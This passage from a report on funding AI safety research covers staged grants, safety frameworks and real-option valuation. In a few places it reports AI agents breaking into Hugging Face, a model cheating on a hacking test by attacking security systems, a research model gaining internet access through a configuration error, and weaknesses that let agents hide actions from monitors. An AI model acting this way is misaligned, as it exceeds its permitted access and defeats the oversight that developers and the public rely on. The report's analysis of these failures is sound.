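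The result also depends on what the company does with the money it saves. With its $85 million, the example company can fund the compliance package, both product safeguards and the oversight pilot, and have $5 million left over. If the foundation pays for the misuse safeguards, the company has $25 million left and can afford the theoretical research, so the foundation has in effect paid for the research even though its grant went to the safeguards. If the company's managers cut the safety budget by $20 million instead, the foundation has only made the shareholders richer. A funder could require the company to keep its total safety spending the same as a condition of the grant, but as Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures showed, outsiders would find this hard to verify.

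Funding work that a company would do anyway can still be worthwhile if the grant gets the work done sooner or makes the results public. A company that develops a better misuse filter may keep it to itself, while a university group with a grant can publish one that smaller developers can use. The foundation should count only the extra speed and the wider use as its contribution.

### Whether preventing small failures hides a warning

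In 2026, some safety advocates argued that paying to prevent small, visible failures can be useless or even harmful. Companies and governments base their safety spending partly on what has gone wrong, so if a foundation pays to prevent these failures, AI looks safer and they spend less. The argument does not apply once AI systems are capable of taking control, because the next failure could then be catastrophic. It also does not apply to research that has little effect on today's failures, such as theoretical work or ways to verify a treaty.

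Suppose a break-in by AI agents costs its victims $50 million, and alarm over it leads a company to fund research worth $100 million to society. Preventing the break-in would then leave society $50 million worse off. If the research were worth only $10 million, preventing the break-in would leave society $40 million better off. A funder cannot tell which case it is in, but the victims' loss is certain. It also seems wrong to let people be robbed so that a company will fund research, when the victims never agreed to this.

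The events of 2026 partly support the argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in probably contributed to OpenAI's new safety monitoring and its shift of computing power to safety. But much of that computing power may have gone to monitoring today's agents. A visible failure may therefore lead a company to prevent similar failures without funding any long-horizon research. Tan is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Suicide Region* that small disasters will not stop a race unless the racers themselves bear the losses from ruin.

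Companies can also learn about a danger without anyone being hurt. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Good evidence of a risk can persuade such a developer to give up more. That evidence could come from a test, or from a monitor that blocks a dangerous action and records what the agent was trying to do. If the developer published these records, agent monitoring would both prevent failures and provide warnings. But a blocked action would probably alarm the public less than a real break-in, and a company may prefer not to publish it.

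Redwood Research also claims that a more capable developer will spend more on safety, provided it shares safety researchers' concerns and is rushing only because it has to. Each further step of progress is worth less to a developer that is already moving quickly, so it loses less by giving some up. Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances soon reach rivals through products and new hires. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that extra resources make AGI safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when there are many. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that helping a careful developer get ahead will increase its safety spending, particularly in a crowded race.

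The idea of a safety budget can mislead when the pressure on a developer comes from people who misunderstand the risk. Redwood Research points out that the developer will then choose whatever measures satisfy those people, which may do little for safety. This also weakens the case for letting small failures happen, because a frightened public may demand measures that look reassuring but don't reduce the larger danger.

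### What outside funders have paid for

The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 it had more than £27 million available and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, public agencies and charities also support the fund.

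OpenAI's explanation for funding outside teams fits the claim that companies leave some research unfunded. In a statement quoted by Business Today, it said these teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation’s roadmap". OpenAI also wants to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. The subjects include cryptography, game theory and computational complexity, and most of the work looks much more like theoretical research than product safeguards. Individual grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million.

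The contribution also shows that a developer will pay for some research that brings it little direct return. A strict reading of Shavell's model would predict almost no such spending. But £5.6 million is a small sum for OpenAI, and the good publicity may have been worth part of it. Sharing the cost also makes contributing more attractive, because a company that pays a fifth of the bill can use all the published results. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the fund chooses, so its money only increases the number the fund can support.

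It is harder to establish whether the fund as a whole adds to what others would have spent. The quality of the 60 winners' research does not show this, but the fund could gather evidence by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them soon found money elsewhere, the successful projects would probably have found it too, and the fund's real contribution would be smaller than £27 million. If most of them gave up, the successful projects probably depended on the grants.

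*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after the Hugging Face break-in. That single grant is larger than the whole UK fund. OpenAI wanted the investigation and could easily have paid for it, but investigators who depend on OpenAI for their income have a reason to go easy on it. The grant paid for a group that already had the staff and independence to investigate when OpenAI needed it, and a developer cannot buy that independence for itself.

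Future philanthropic money may be less independent of the developers. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, though safety research would get only part of that. If their shares then fell sharply, donors would have less to give just as the developers came under pressure to cut their own research. A grant that had merely duplicated a company's spending could become the only money for that work, so a safety funder has good reason to keep some reserves in assets that do not depend on AI.

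## Funding research in stages

A funder that keeps money in reserve can pay for a small first part of a research project and decide about the rest after seeing the result. This suits research whose value is hard to estimate, because the first part can improve the estimate.

### Stages, gates and verdicts

The best-known method of staged funding is Robert Cooper's stage-gate process, which comes from product development. It dates from the 1980s, when many companies had too many projects and no clear rules for ending the bad ones, according to *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, published by PDMA, an association of product developers. In *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, Cooper cites studies in which about 75% of American product developers used some form of the process.

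A stage is a block of work with its own budget. A project must pass a gate before each stage to receive that stage's budget. At the gate, the team summarises what it has learned, and senior managers judge the project against the criteria they use for every project. Stage-Gate, the firm that markets the process, lists six criteria: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's existing skills, and financial reward against risk.

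The managers then give one of four verdicts. "Go" releases the money for the next stage, "kill" ends the project, and "recycle" sends the team back to redo part of the stage. "Hold" pauses the project, for example when the work is good but the money is not yet available.

### What the pilot is worth

The example company's oversight research needs $5 million for a pilot and $45 million for a second stage. The method has a 20% chance of working, and would then be worth $200 million. If the company commits all $50 million at the start, the expected value is

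$$0.2 \times 200 - 50 = -10,$$

a loss of $10 million. If it pays for the pilot first and buys the second stage only after a success, the expected value is

$$-5 + 0.2 \times (200 - 45) = 26,$$

a gain of $26 million. The method is no more likely to work and no more valuable than before. The whole $36 million difference comes from the 80% of cases in which the company does not spend the second $45 million. Staging may also delay the result, but the delay would have to be expensive to matter. If it lowered the method's worth from $200 million to $180 million, the staged project would still be worth $22 million.

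The calculation assumes that the pilot always gives the right answer. A real pilot can give a false negative, which means that it fails although the method would have worked at full scale. The team may have too few examples, or may test the method on a model too weak to show its advantage. A pilot can also give a false positive, and the company then spends $45 million on a method that doesn't work. Let *s* be the chance that the pilot approves a method that works, and *f* the chance that it approves one that doesn't. The value in millions is

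$$-5 + 0.2\,s\,(200-45) - 0.8\,f\,(45) = -5 + 31s - 36f.$$

| Chance of approving a method that works | Chance of approving one that doesn't | Value of the staged project |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $26 million |
| 80% | 0% | $19.8 million |
| 50% | 0% | $10.5 million |
| 80% | 10% | $16.2 million |
| 50% | 25% | $1.5 million |
| 100% | 100% | −$10 million |

The last row shows a gate that approves everything, which is the same as committing all the money at the start. A pilot with no false positives pays for itself if it detects at least 16% of working methods, so it can miss most of them and still be worth funding.

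False negatives are also the reason to have a "recycle" verdict. Suppose the pilot misses half of the methods that work and has just failed. The chance that the method works has fallen from 20% to 11%, but a second $5 million pilot would still be worth about $3.6 million after its cost. The second pilot has to be a different experiment, though. If the first one failed because the model was too weak, repeating it on the same model would probably fail again.

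### Evidence from grants and new products

The US Department of Energy has funded small firms in stages through its Small Business Innovation Research programme. A first-phase grant of $150,000 pays for early testing, and a year later the winners may apply for $1 million for a demonstration, according to slides by the economist Sabrina Howell for the National Academies.

Howell used the department's rankings of applicants from 1995 to 2013 to compare firms just above the cut-off for a grant with firms just below it (a regression discontinuity design). The two groups are closely alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that the first grant raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. Patents and revenue also rose. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*,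 reports stronger effects for firms that had more trouble raising money.

Howell thinks it unlikely that the grant produced the result by acting as a seal of approval. ITIF (2017), a Washington think tank, quotes her view that the money pays for "proof-of-concept work that reduces investor uncertainty about the technology". The oversight pilot is also meant to reduce uncertainty through proof-of-concept work.

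The second grant was nearly seven times larger but had much less effect. Howell found that it led to some additional patents but had no clear effect on venture capital. One reason is that many of the strongest first-phase winners had already found private investors and did not apply again, so the second grant went disproportionately to firms that investors had passed over. These results are a poor guide to oversight research, which has no private investors ready to fund a second stage, so the work may end if the funder stops after a successful pilot.

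The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied funders who wait longer before judging research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports biologists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Grants from the government's National Institutes of Health last three to five years, have more specific aims, and end at once if they are not renewed. According to MIT News, the researchers compared 73 scientists whom the institute began funding between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a prestigious government grant, and tracked their work through 2006. They estimated that the institute's support almost doubled the number of papers a scientist published in the most-cited 1%. The institute's scientists also took up new subjects more often and published more papers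 that did badly.

The institute chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and the researchers could match scientists only on their past records. The institute also gives more money, so its tolerance of failure may not fully explain the results. It still has gates, since it reviews its scientists and drops some. The study is therefore evidence for long stages and a forgiving first gate, but it provides little evidence about funding without any gates.

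Strict criteria can also do harm. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, argue that rigorous gate reviews make a project inflexible. A team that must meet fixed criteria sticks to the plan managers approved, fails to learn from what goes wrong, and, if the product is novel, brings a worse one to market. The explanation is convincing, although managers may also impose the strictest reviews on projects they already doubt, which would make strictness look more harmful than it is.

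When to place the first gate depends on how long it takes to learn whether the work is succeeding. An engineer can often find out in a year whether a prototype battery holds its charge. If researchers need four years to learn whether an approach works, a gate after one year mostly measures how their first attempt went.

### What a gate for long-horizon research should ask

After the pilot, the company must decide whether to spend another $45 million on the oversight method. Success is worth $200 million, so the spending is justified only if the chance of success is above 22.5%. That chance was 20% before the pilot. If 80% of methods that work pass the pilot, along with 10% of those that don't, a pass raises the chance to 67% and a failure lowers it to 5%. Either result is enough to decide whether to continue, so the pilot can be worth its cost even if the method fails it.

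A vaguer pilot might be equally likely to raise the chance to 25% or lower it to 15%. The company would go ahead only after the better result, with an expected gain of $5 million. Since it would get that result half the time, the pilot would be worth $2.5 million but cost $5 million. At each gate, the company should therefore check how much the uncertainty fell and whether the change was large enough to affect the next decision.

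Because any team can claim to have learned something, the funder can have the team write down before the stage begins which results would suggest that the method is more likely to work and which would suggest that it is less likely. Outside reviewers can also record their own estimates of the method's chances before and after the stage.

At the gate, the funder should ask what a negative result would mean, since some are as hard to interpret as the one Evan Hubinger worried about in his work on a deceptive version of Claude. A funder who ended such a project after one null result might be rejecting a sound idea because the experiment was weak. "Recycle" would be a better verdict if the team can describe a stronger experiment.

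Some of the usual criteria should not be used at this gate. Market attractiveness is irrelevant to research that has no product, and judging by financial reward would count against work that mostly benefits outsiders. Counting papers rewards teams that split their results into small pieces. Requiring strict adherence to the original plan penalizes a team for responding to what it found, the problem Sethi and Iqbal describe.

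Cooper has changed his view of gates. In the 2026 article for PDMA, he and a co-author say that gates should "maximize learning velocity rather than optimize investment decisions", because AI lets companies build and test prototypes in days. But what a team learns at a gate matters to a funder mainly because it improves later funding decisions. A gate that rewards fast learning would also favour projects with quick experiments over theoretical research, regardless of which is more valuable.

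How strict a funder should be about continuing to a second stage depends on whose benefits it counts. Suppose an oversight method is worth $200 million to the company but $1 billion to society. A foundation that counts the full benefit to society should fund the second stage if the chance of success is above 4.5%. If the pilot misses a fifth of working methods and never approves a bad one, the chance of success after a failed pilot is still 4.8%. The foundation should therefore fund the second stage whatever the pilot shows, and it doesn't need to wait for the result. The company should stop if the pilot fails. A foundation that uses a company's threshold will therefore reject too much research.

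The theoretical research is harder to stage, because no result after a year could show whether the project will lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The company could give the team a quarter of the money and check after a year whether the theory predicts something that a small experiment could test, such as which kinds of training lead a model to hide its goals. If it doesn't, the team might still be right, but the company would have a good reason to hold back the other $15 million for now.

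### Safeguarded AI, and a gate that ARIA never reached

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, built stages into its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to use mathematical models and proofs to give numerical guarantees about what an AI system will do. A "gatekeeper" would check another AI's proposed actions against a model of the world and a definition of safety.

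ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered a total of £1 million to as many as five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the machine-learning part of the programme. ARIA would then give £18 million to a single organisation, or to none if no proposal was convincing enough. For another part of the programme, which would build applications for areas such as power grids, ARIA planned to give £5.4 million to about ten teams and a further £8.4 million roughly a year later. A £14.2 million call for software tools had a go/no-go decision after 12 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

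ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in autumn 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and he thought that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon appear without it. When he told colleagues that the selection would probably end with no winner, the chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately.

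The money went to the software tools instead, according to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason for the new direction: international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped the planned £8.4 million second phase for applications but let the existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says it was considering extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well.

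Staging clearly helped ARIA, which had committed £1 million to the proposal teams and could still move the other £18 million. But the gate was designed to find the best proposal, while the decision depended on whether anyone still needed the work. Funders of long-horizon research should ask this counterfactual question from philanthropy at every gate, since AI developers may solve part of the problem themselves between stages. However, Dalrymple's answer was a forecast, and if AI companies do not develop these abilities in a form that others can use for safety, ARIA will have stopped too early.

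The cancellation also wasted applicants' time, a loss that ARIA's budget does not show. Teams had spent months on proposals that nobody would judge, including any teams that applied without first-phase money. If funders do this often, good researchers will stop applying for staged grants or will ask for more money at the start.

ARIA has since moved to much shorter stages for some cybersecurity research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) announced £20 million for cybersecurity, including about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams that build software with machine-checked proofs of its security. These teams work in eight-week cycles. A team builds for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for one week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the attack and choosing a new target, which ARIA must approve. A 10-month project would need about five of these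 approvals, and a 15-month project about eight.

This suits software, because an attack either succeeds or fails and the builders know within days. It would suit the programme's theoretical work badly, because eight weeks is very little time to find a new mathematical language for describing physical systems. ARIA has kept funding that work as a longer-term bet, but the new applications money is going to a problem with quick feedback and urgent commercial demand. A funder who values fast learning should watch for this shift, because it can gradually turn a long-horizon budget into a product-safeguards budget without anyone deciding to make the change.

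### Gates on capability

A developer's safety framework also contains gates, but a project passes them by being safe enough rather than promising enough. If a model shows a dangerous capability, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. The developer therefore has to spend money on safety before the product can go ahead, whereas passing a research gate releases money for research.

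A rule that blocks releases until safeguards are in place can make safety spending worthwhile for a company that cares only about profit. Suppose the example company's framework forbids it to release an agent without monitoring. If a missing monitor would delay the release by eight weeks, and each week costs $10 million in lost sales, the delay would cost $80 million. The company then has a strong reason to spend $25 million on monitoring beforehand. But if everyone expects managers to waive the rule three times in four, the expected cost of the delay falls to $20 million, which is less than the price of monitoring, and this reason for buying it disappears. A framework's effect on the budget therefore depends on whether staff believe the company will actually delay a release.

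Under its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with required protections, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 removed this unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It also argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on. Any future pause would depend on how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was.

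The argument has some force. In the two-company race described earlier, a company that drops out alone does worse than if it continues. But its rival would also stop if it were sure the first company would stay out, and a pledge that holds only when competitors are behind cannot provide that assurance. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. Keeping a promise to pause was always going to hurt a company most when rivals were close, which was also when the promise would have mattered most.

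*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. Many expect the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. In November, however, Anthropic announced a training delay that no rule required, which makes that prediction look too pessimistic. Still, its staff can no longer assume when planning that a missing safeguard will stop a model.

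The new version relies on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review. These can expose a company that falls behind, but none of them stops a training run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. Frequent revision is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but a team that needs two years to develop a safeguard can't tell what the gate will require when the safeguard is ready.

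### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI did pause AI training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the July break-in at Hugging Face had also reached four other services. Then on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

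OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while staff ran smaller experiments, tested the safeguards and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly from the internet, too. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

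OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. In Cooper's terms, this was a "hold" verdict with conditions, which OpenAI followed at what it calls "great cost". Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns, and noted that Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge six months earlier.

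OpenAI kept to the gate but partly improvised it. An attack on another company had prompted much of the pause, and OpenAI wrote some of the requirements while training was stopped. It also judged for itself whether it had met them. Its published evidence included a test in which models could cheat on a difficult hacking task by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around the July break-in, so the result is mainly evidence that Astra would not repeat a known failure.

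Within weeks there was a different failure, in which one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and the company paused training again until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The August requirements had evidently not been strict enough. METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

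By November OpenAI required a safety review each time a model moved from one stage to the next. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which a model is first confined to research, then available to employees, and finally released to customers. A planned review is better than an emergency pause because staff know about it beforehand and can prepare the safeguards in time.

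The August pause led OpenAI to spend money on monitoring and containing its existing models. A framework gate will lead a developer to fund long-horizon research only if passing it requires evidence that nobody can yet produce. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moves toward such a requirement by proposing that developers write structured safety documentation, and ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If OpenAI refused to continue without a convincing safety case, it would have a commercial reason to fund research like the example company's oversight project. So far OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, so a run can go ahead on weaker evidence.

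## When it pays to wait before spending

A funder who has split a project into stages still has to decide when to start the first one. Waiting a year may save money if the rules or the technology will be clearer by then, but if the harm comes first, the losses may far exceed the savings. Economists analyse this choice as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to start, delay, enlarge or abandon a project after learning more. The idea comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share falls below that price, the holder doesn't buy it.

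A stage gate is a procedure for making a decision, while a real option is the freedom to decide either way. If the example company could buy agent monitoring in any month, it would have an option to delay even if it never scheduled a review. Managers who approve every project at every gate follow the procedure but don't use the option.

A company that makes good use of the option to wait can name the fact it is waiting for and say what it will do once it knows. If its managers only agree to discuss the matter again next quarter, they are being indecisive, and the company has the drawbacks of delay without any benefit.

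### What makes waiting valuable

Waiting has value when a company cannot get its money back, does not know what the project will be worth, and will learn more in the meantime. The OECD gives the same conditions for public projects. If a company could resell an asset for what it paid, it would have no reason to wait, because it could buy now and reverse the decision later. Renting computing power by the month is nearly that easy to reverse, but a reporting system built around one country's rules would be hard to resell because hardly anyone else would want it.

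Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows the effect with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At a 10% discount rate the factory is worth $1,100 today, so building it now yields an expected net gain of $300.

If the firm waits a year, it can see whether the price rises and build only if it does. The factory would then be worth $1,650, which is $850 more than it costs. Half of that gain, discounted by a year, is $386. Being able to wait is therefore worth $86 to the firm, even though it gives up the first year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, those lost sales would outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake, and the firm should build at once.

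### How far benefits should exceed costs

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived a general rule. They begin with a government that wants to dig a canal through Everglades National Park. It can postpone the canal but cannot restore the park afterwards, so it should dig only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later brought the rule to a wide audience in a 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In Pindyck's notation, a firm should invest once the project's value reaches

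$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I, \qquad \beta = \frac12 - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}.$$

Here *I* is the cost of the project and *V*\* is the value that justifies paying it. The interest rate is *r*, and *σ* is the volatility, or how much the project's value moves around in a year. The share of the project's value that the firm gives up by waiting a year is *δ*. The formula combines *r*, *σ* and *δ* into *β*, which is always above 1, so *V*\* is always higher than *I*.

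With an interest rate of 4%, the rule gives these thresholds for a $20 million project:

| Volatility (*σ*) | Yearly cost of waiting (*δ*) | Threshold as a multiple of cost | Value needed to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.42 | $28 million |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | $40 million |
| 40% | 4% | 3.73 | $75 million |
| 20% | 10% | 1.29 | $26 million |
| 20% | 50% | 1.04 | $21 million |

The second row shows the best-known result, McDonald and Siegel's finding that under quite ordinary conditions a firm should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. But that multiple is a poor guide to product safeguards. Agent monitoring costs $25 million and avoids $40 million of expected loss over two years, or 1.6 times its cost. A manager who required a factor of two would postpone it, yet a year's delay would forfeit half of that benefit. The last row is therefore the closer match, and monitoring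 easily meets its threshold.

The formula also assumes that the opportunity lasts forever and that its value drifts at random. Compliance work has a deadline, and its value tends to change all at once when a legislature or a standards body decides something. For such cases it is easier to list the possible outcomes and compare their costs.

### A compliance system that may need rebuilding

Suppose $20 million of the example company's compliance package pays for a record-keeping system, and the technical standard for it is still a draft. If the company builds now, there is a 50% chance that the final standard will force a complete rebuild. The expected cost is

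$$20 + 0.5 \times 20 = 30$$

million dollars. If the company waits a year for the final text, it builds once, for $20 million, but goes without the system in the meantime. Say this exposure costs it $6 million in expected losses, from incidents the system would have caught and customers who choose a better-prepared rival. Waiting then costs $26 million and is the better choice. It remains so until the exposure passes $10 million, the expected cost of the rebuild.

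All this assumes that the duty does not yet apply. If it does, the company would break the law by waiting, and the earlier objections to treating a fine as a price would apply.

The answer changes if the company could reuse half of the first system. The expected cost of rebuilding would then be only $5 million, less than the exposure, and the company should build now. It should also build now if it doubts that the standard will arrive on time. Let *p* be the chance that the final text appears within the year, and suppose that otherwise the company has to build from the draft anyway, with the same risk of a rebuild. Waiting costs

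$$6 + 20p + 30(1-p) = 36 - 10p$$

million dollars, which is below $30 million only if *p* is above 60%. A company that had waited for the EU's high-risk rules to settle would have had to make this kind of guess, because the postponement became law only days before the original date.

Counting other people's losses can also reverse the decision. If customers would lose another $5 million during the year, the total exposure is $11 million, and society would be better off if the company built now. The company would still wait if it counted only its own $6 million.

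The company may be able to build part of the system now and the rest next year. Perhaps $8 million of it, such as secure storage for incident records, would be needed under any version of the standard. Building that part first still costs $20 million in total. If it halves the exposure, the plan costs $23 million with the remaining half included, which is less than building all of the system now or waiting to build any of it.

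Pindyck concludes from this kind of calculation that stable, credible policy may matter more than tax incentives or interest rates when governments want firms to invest. Each time legislators move a deadline or rewrite a duty, they give companies another reason to delay spending on the next one.

### Waiting to see in computer security

The Gordon–Loeb model helps a firm decide how much to spend on security, but *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* points out that the original version is static and so cannot address when to spend. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn addressed that question in 2003 and revisited their example with Lei Zhou in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015).

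In the example, a firm can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for $1 million, with no refund. The consultants would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal chances, and after one month the firm will know which. Hiring them now saves an expected $1.44 million, or $440,000 after the fee. If the firm waits a month, it will hire them only if the losses turn out to be high. It would then save $2.2 million over the remaining eleven months, or $1.2 million after the fee. There is a 50% chance of this, so the expected gain from waiting is $600,000. The option to wait is therefore worth $160,000.

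This explains why spending on security only after a breach could be rational, even though it looks careless. After the retailer Target discovered a major breach in December 2013, it told investors that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in more secure payment cards. Gordon and his colleagues treat this as a striking example. It does not show that Target's earlier delay was wise, since a company that had simply neglected the problem would have done the same.

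Better information can make it worthwhile to act sooner. In the 2015 version, the firm joins a group whose members share details of their breaches, which lets it predict its own losses with 85% accuracy. It hires the consultants at once if it forecasts high losses and waits a month if it forecasts low ones. This plan is worth $646,000, which is $46,000 more than always waiting, and it remains the better choice as long as the forecasts are more than about 72% accurate. The incident reports that AI developers must now file with American states could serve the same purpose if the states shared what they learned.

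The firm in the example learns by suffering a month of breaches, which is tolerable when the worst month costs $200,000. Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. Kwon and Johnson found fewer failures at hospitals that had spent before a breach, but no detectable benefit from spending in response to one.

### When the harm cannot be undone

Waiting to spend keeps the money available, but it may risk losing something irreplaceable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, studied this problem for land. Developing a wilderness cannot be undone, so a government that preserves it keeps the choice open. If the government will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

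A similar choice arises when a developer considers publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can copy published weights, so the developer can never take them back. Suppose that publishing now brings society $10 million of benefit this year. After that, the published model will bring a further $100 million if it proves hard to misuse, or do $80 million of harm if it proves easy, and each is equally likely. Publishing now is worth

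$$10 + 0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 80 = 20$$

million dollars. If the developer holds the weights back for a year, finds out how easy misuse is, and publishes only if the answer is reassuring, the expected value is $50 million.

Quasi-option value isolates the part of this that comes from learning. Writing *B* for the later benefit or harm, it is

$$E[\max(B,0)] - \max(E[B],0) = 50 - 10 = 40.$$

The first term is the value of choosing next year's action after learning the facts. The second is the value of choosing it today, based on the average outcome. The difference is never negative, because a developer can always ignore what it has learned.

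*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that this is the same quantity as the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's work, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that they differ. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the value of the best plan that allows waiting, minus the value of the better choice between spending now and never spending. Here it is $50 million minus $20 million, or $30 million.

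The distinction can affect a decision. If publishing brought $35 million in the first year instead of $10 million, publishing now would be worth $45 million. Comparing that with the quasi-option value of $40 million would favor publishing now, even though waiting would be worth $50 million. Traeger's correct rule adds to the quasi-option value the $10 million that the developer could expect from publishing next year even if it learned nothing.

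Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on the information arriving whether or not the developer acts. This is often untrue of AI. If a developer can discover how people misuse a model only by publishing it, it learns nothing by waiting a year, and publishing now is the better choice on these figures. In practice, the developer can usually give a small group of testers access first. It then learns something about misuse while it can still withdraw the model, though the testers may miss what thousands of strangers would try.

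Irreversible harm can also justify buying a safeguard before anyone knows whether it is needed. Suppose a $20 million safeguard protects against a danger that has a 10% chance of being real, and a year of testing would settle the question. If the danger is real, there is a 50% chance that it causes a $600 million loss during that year. Buying now costs $20 million. Waiting has an expected cost of $32 million, made up of $30 million in losses and $2 million for buying the safeguard later if the danger is real. The company should buy now, even though the safeguard will probably turn out to be unnecessary. If the possible loss were $100 million, the expected cost of waiting would be only $7 million, and the company should wait. The two choices cost the same at a possible loss of $360 million.

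These figures treat the harm as money that someone could in principle repay. A catastrophe that killed most people would leave no later decision for the information to improve, which strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is complete. That case still depends on the 10% figure, which the mere possibility of a catastrophe does not establish.

### A small research team as an option to expand

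A company may also have to spend money now to have the option of investing more later. Pindyck notes that a firm's opportunities to invest come partly from technological knowledge it has built up. A company with no oversight researchers cannot wait until next spring and then start a large oversight programme, because it would have nobody to design the experiments or judge whom to hire.

Suppose a core team costs the example company $2 million a year. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that within three years it will want a much larger programme, and that having the team in place would make that programme worth $30 million more. The expected gain is $9 million and the team costs $6 million over three years, so keeping it is worthwhile. This would be true for any chance above 20%. Unlike the pilot in the previous section, the team does not have to show that any particular method works,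 because its value comes from what the company could do with it.

Uncertainty can discourage large commitments while encouraging small ones, as it did for oil companies in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen, and companies had become less sure of future prices. According to Pindyck, they spent less on developing oil fields but paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill later. A core research team resembles a lease. Uncertainty about which safety methods future systems will need is a reason to delay a $45 million programme but keep several small teams working on different approaches.

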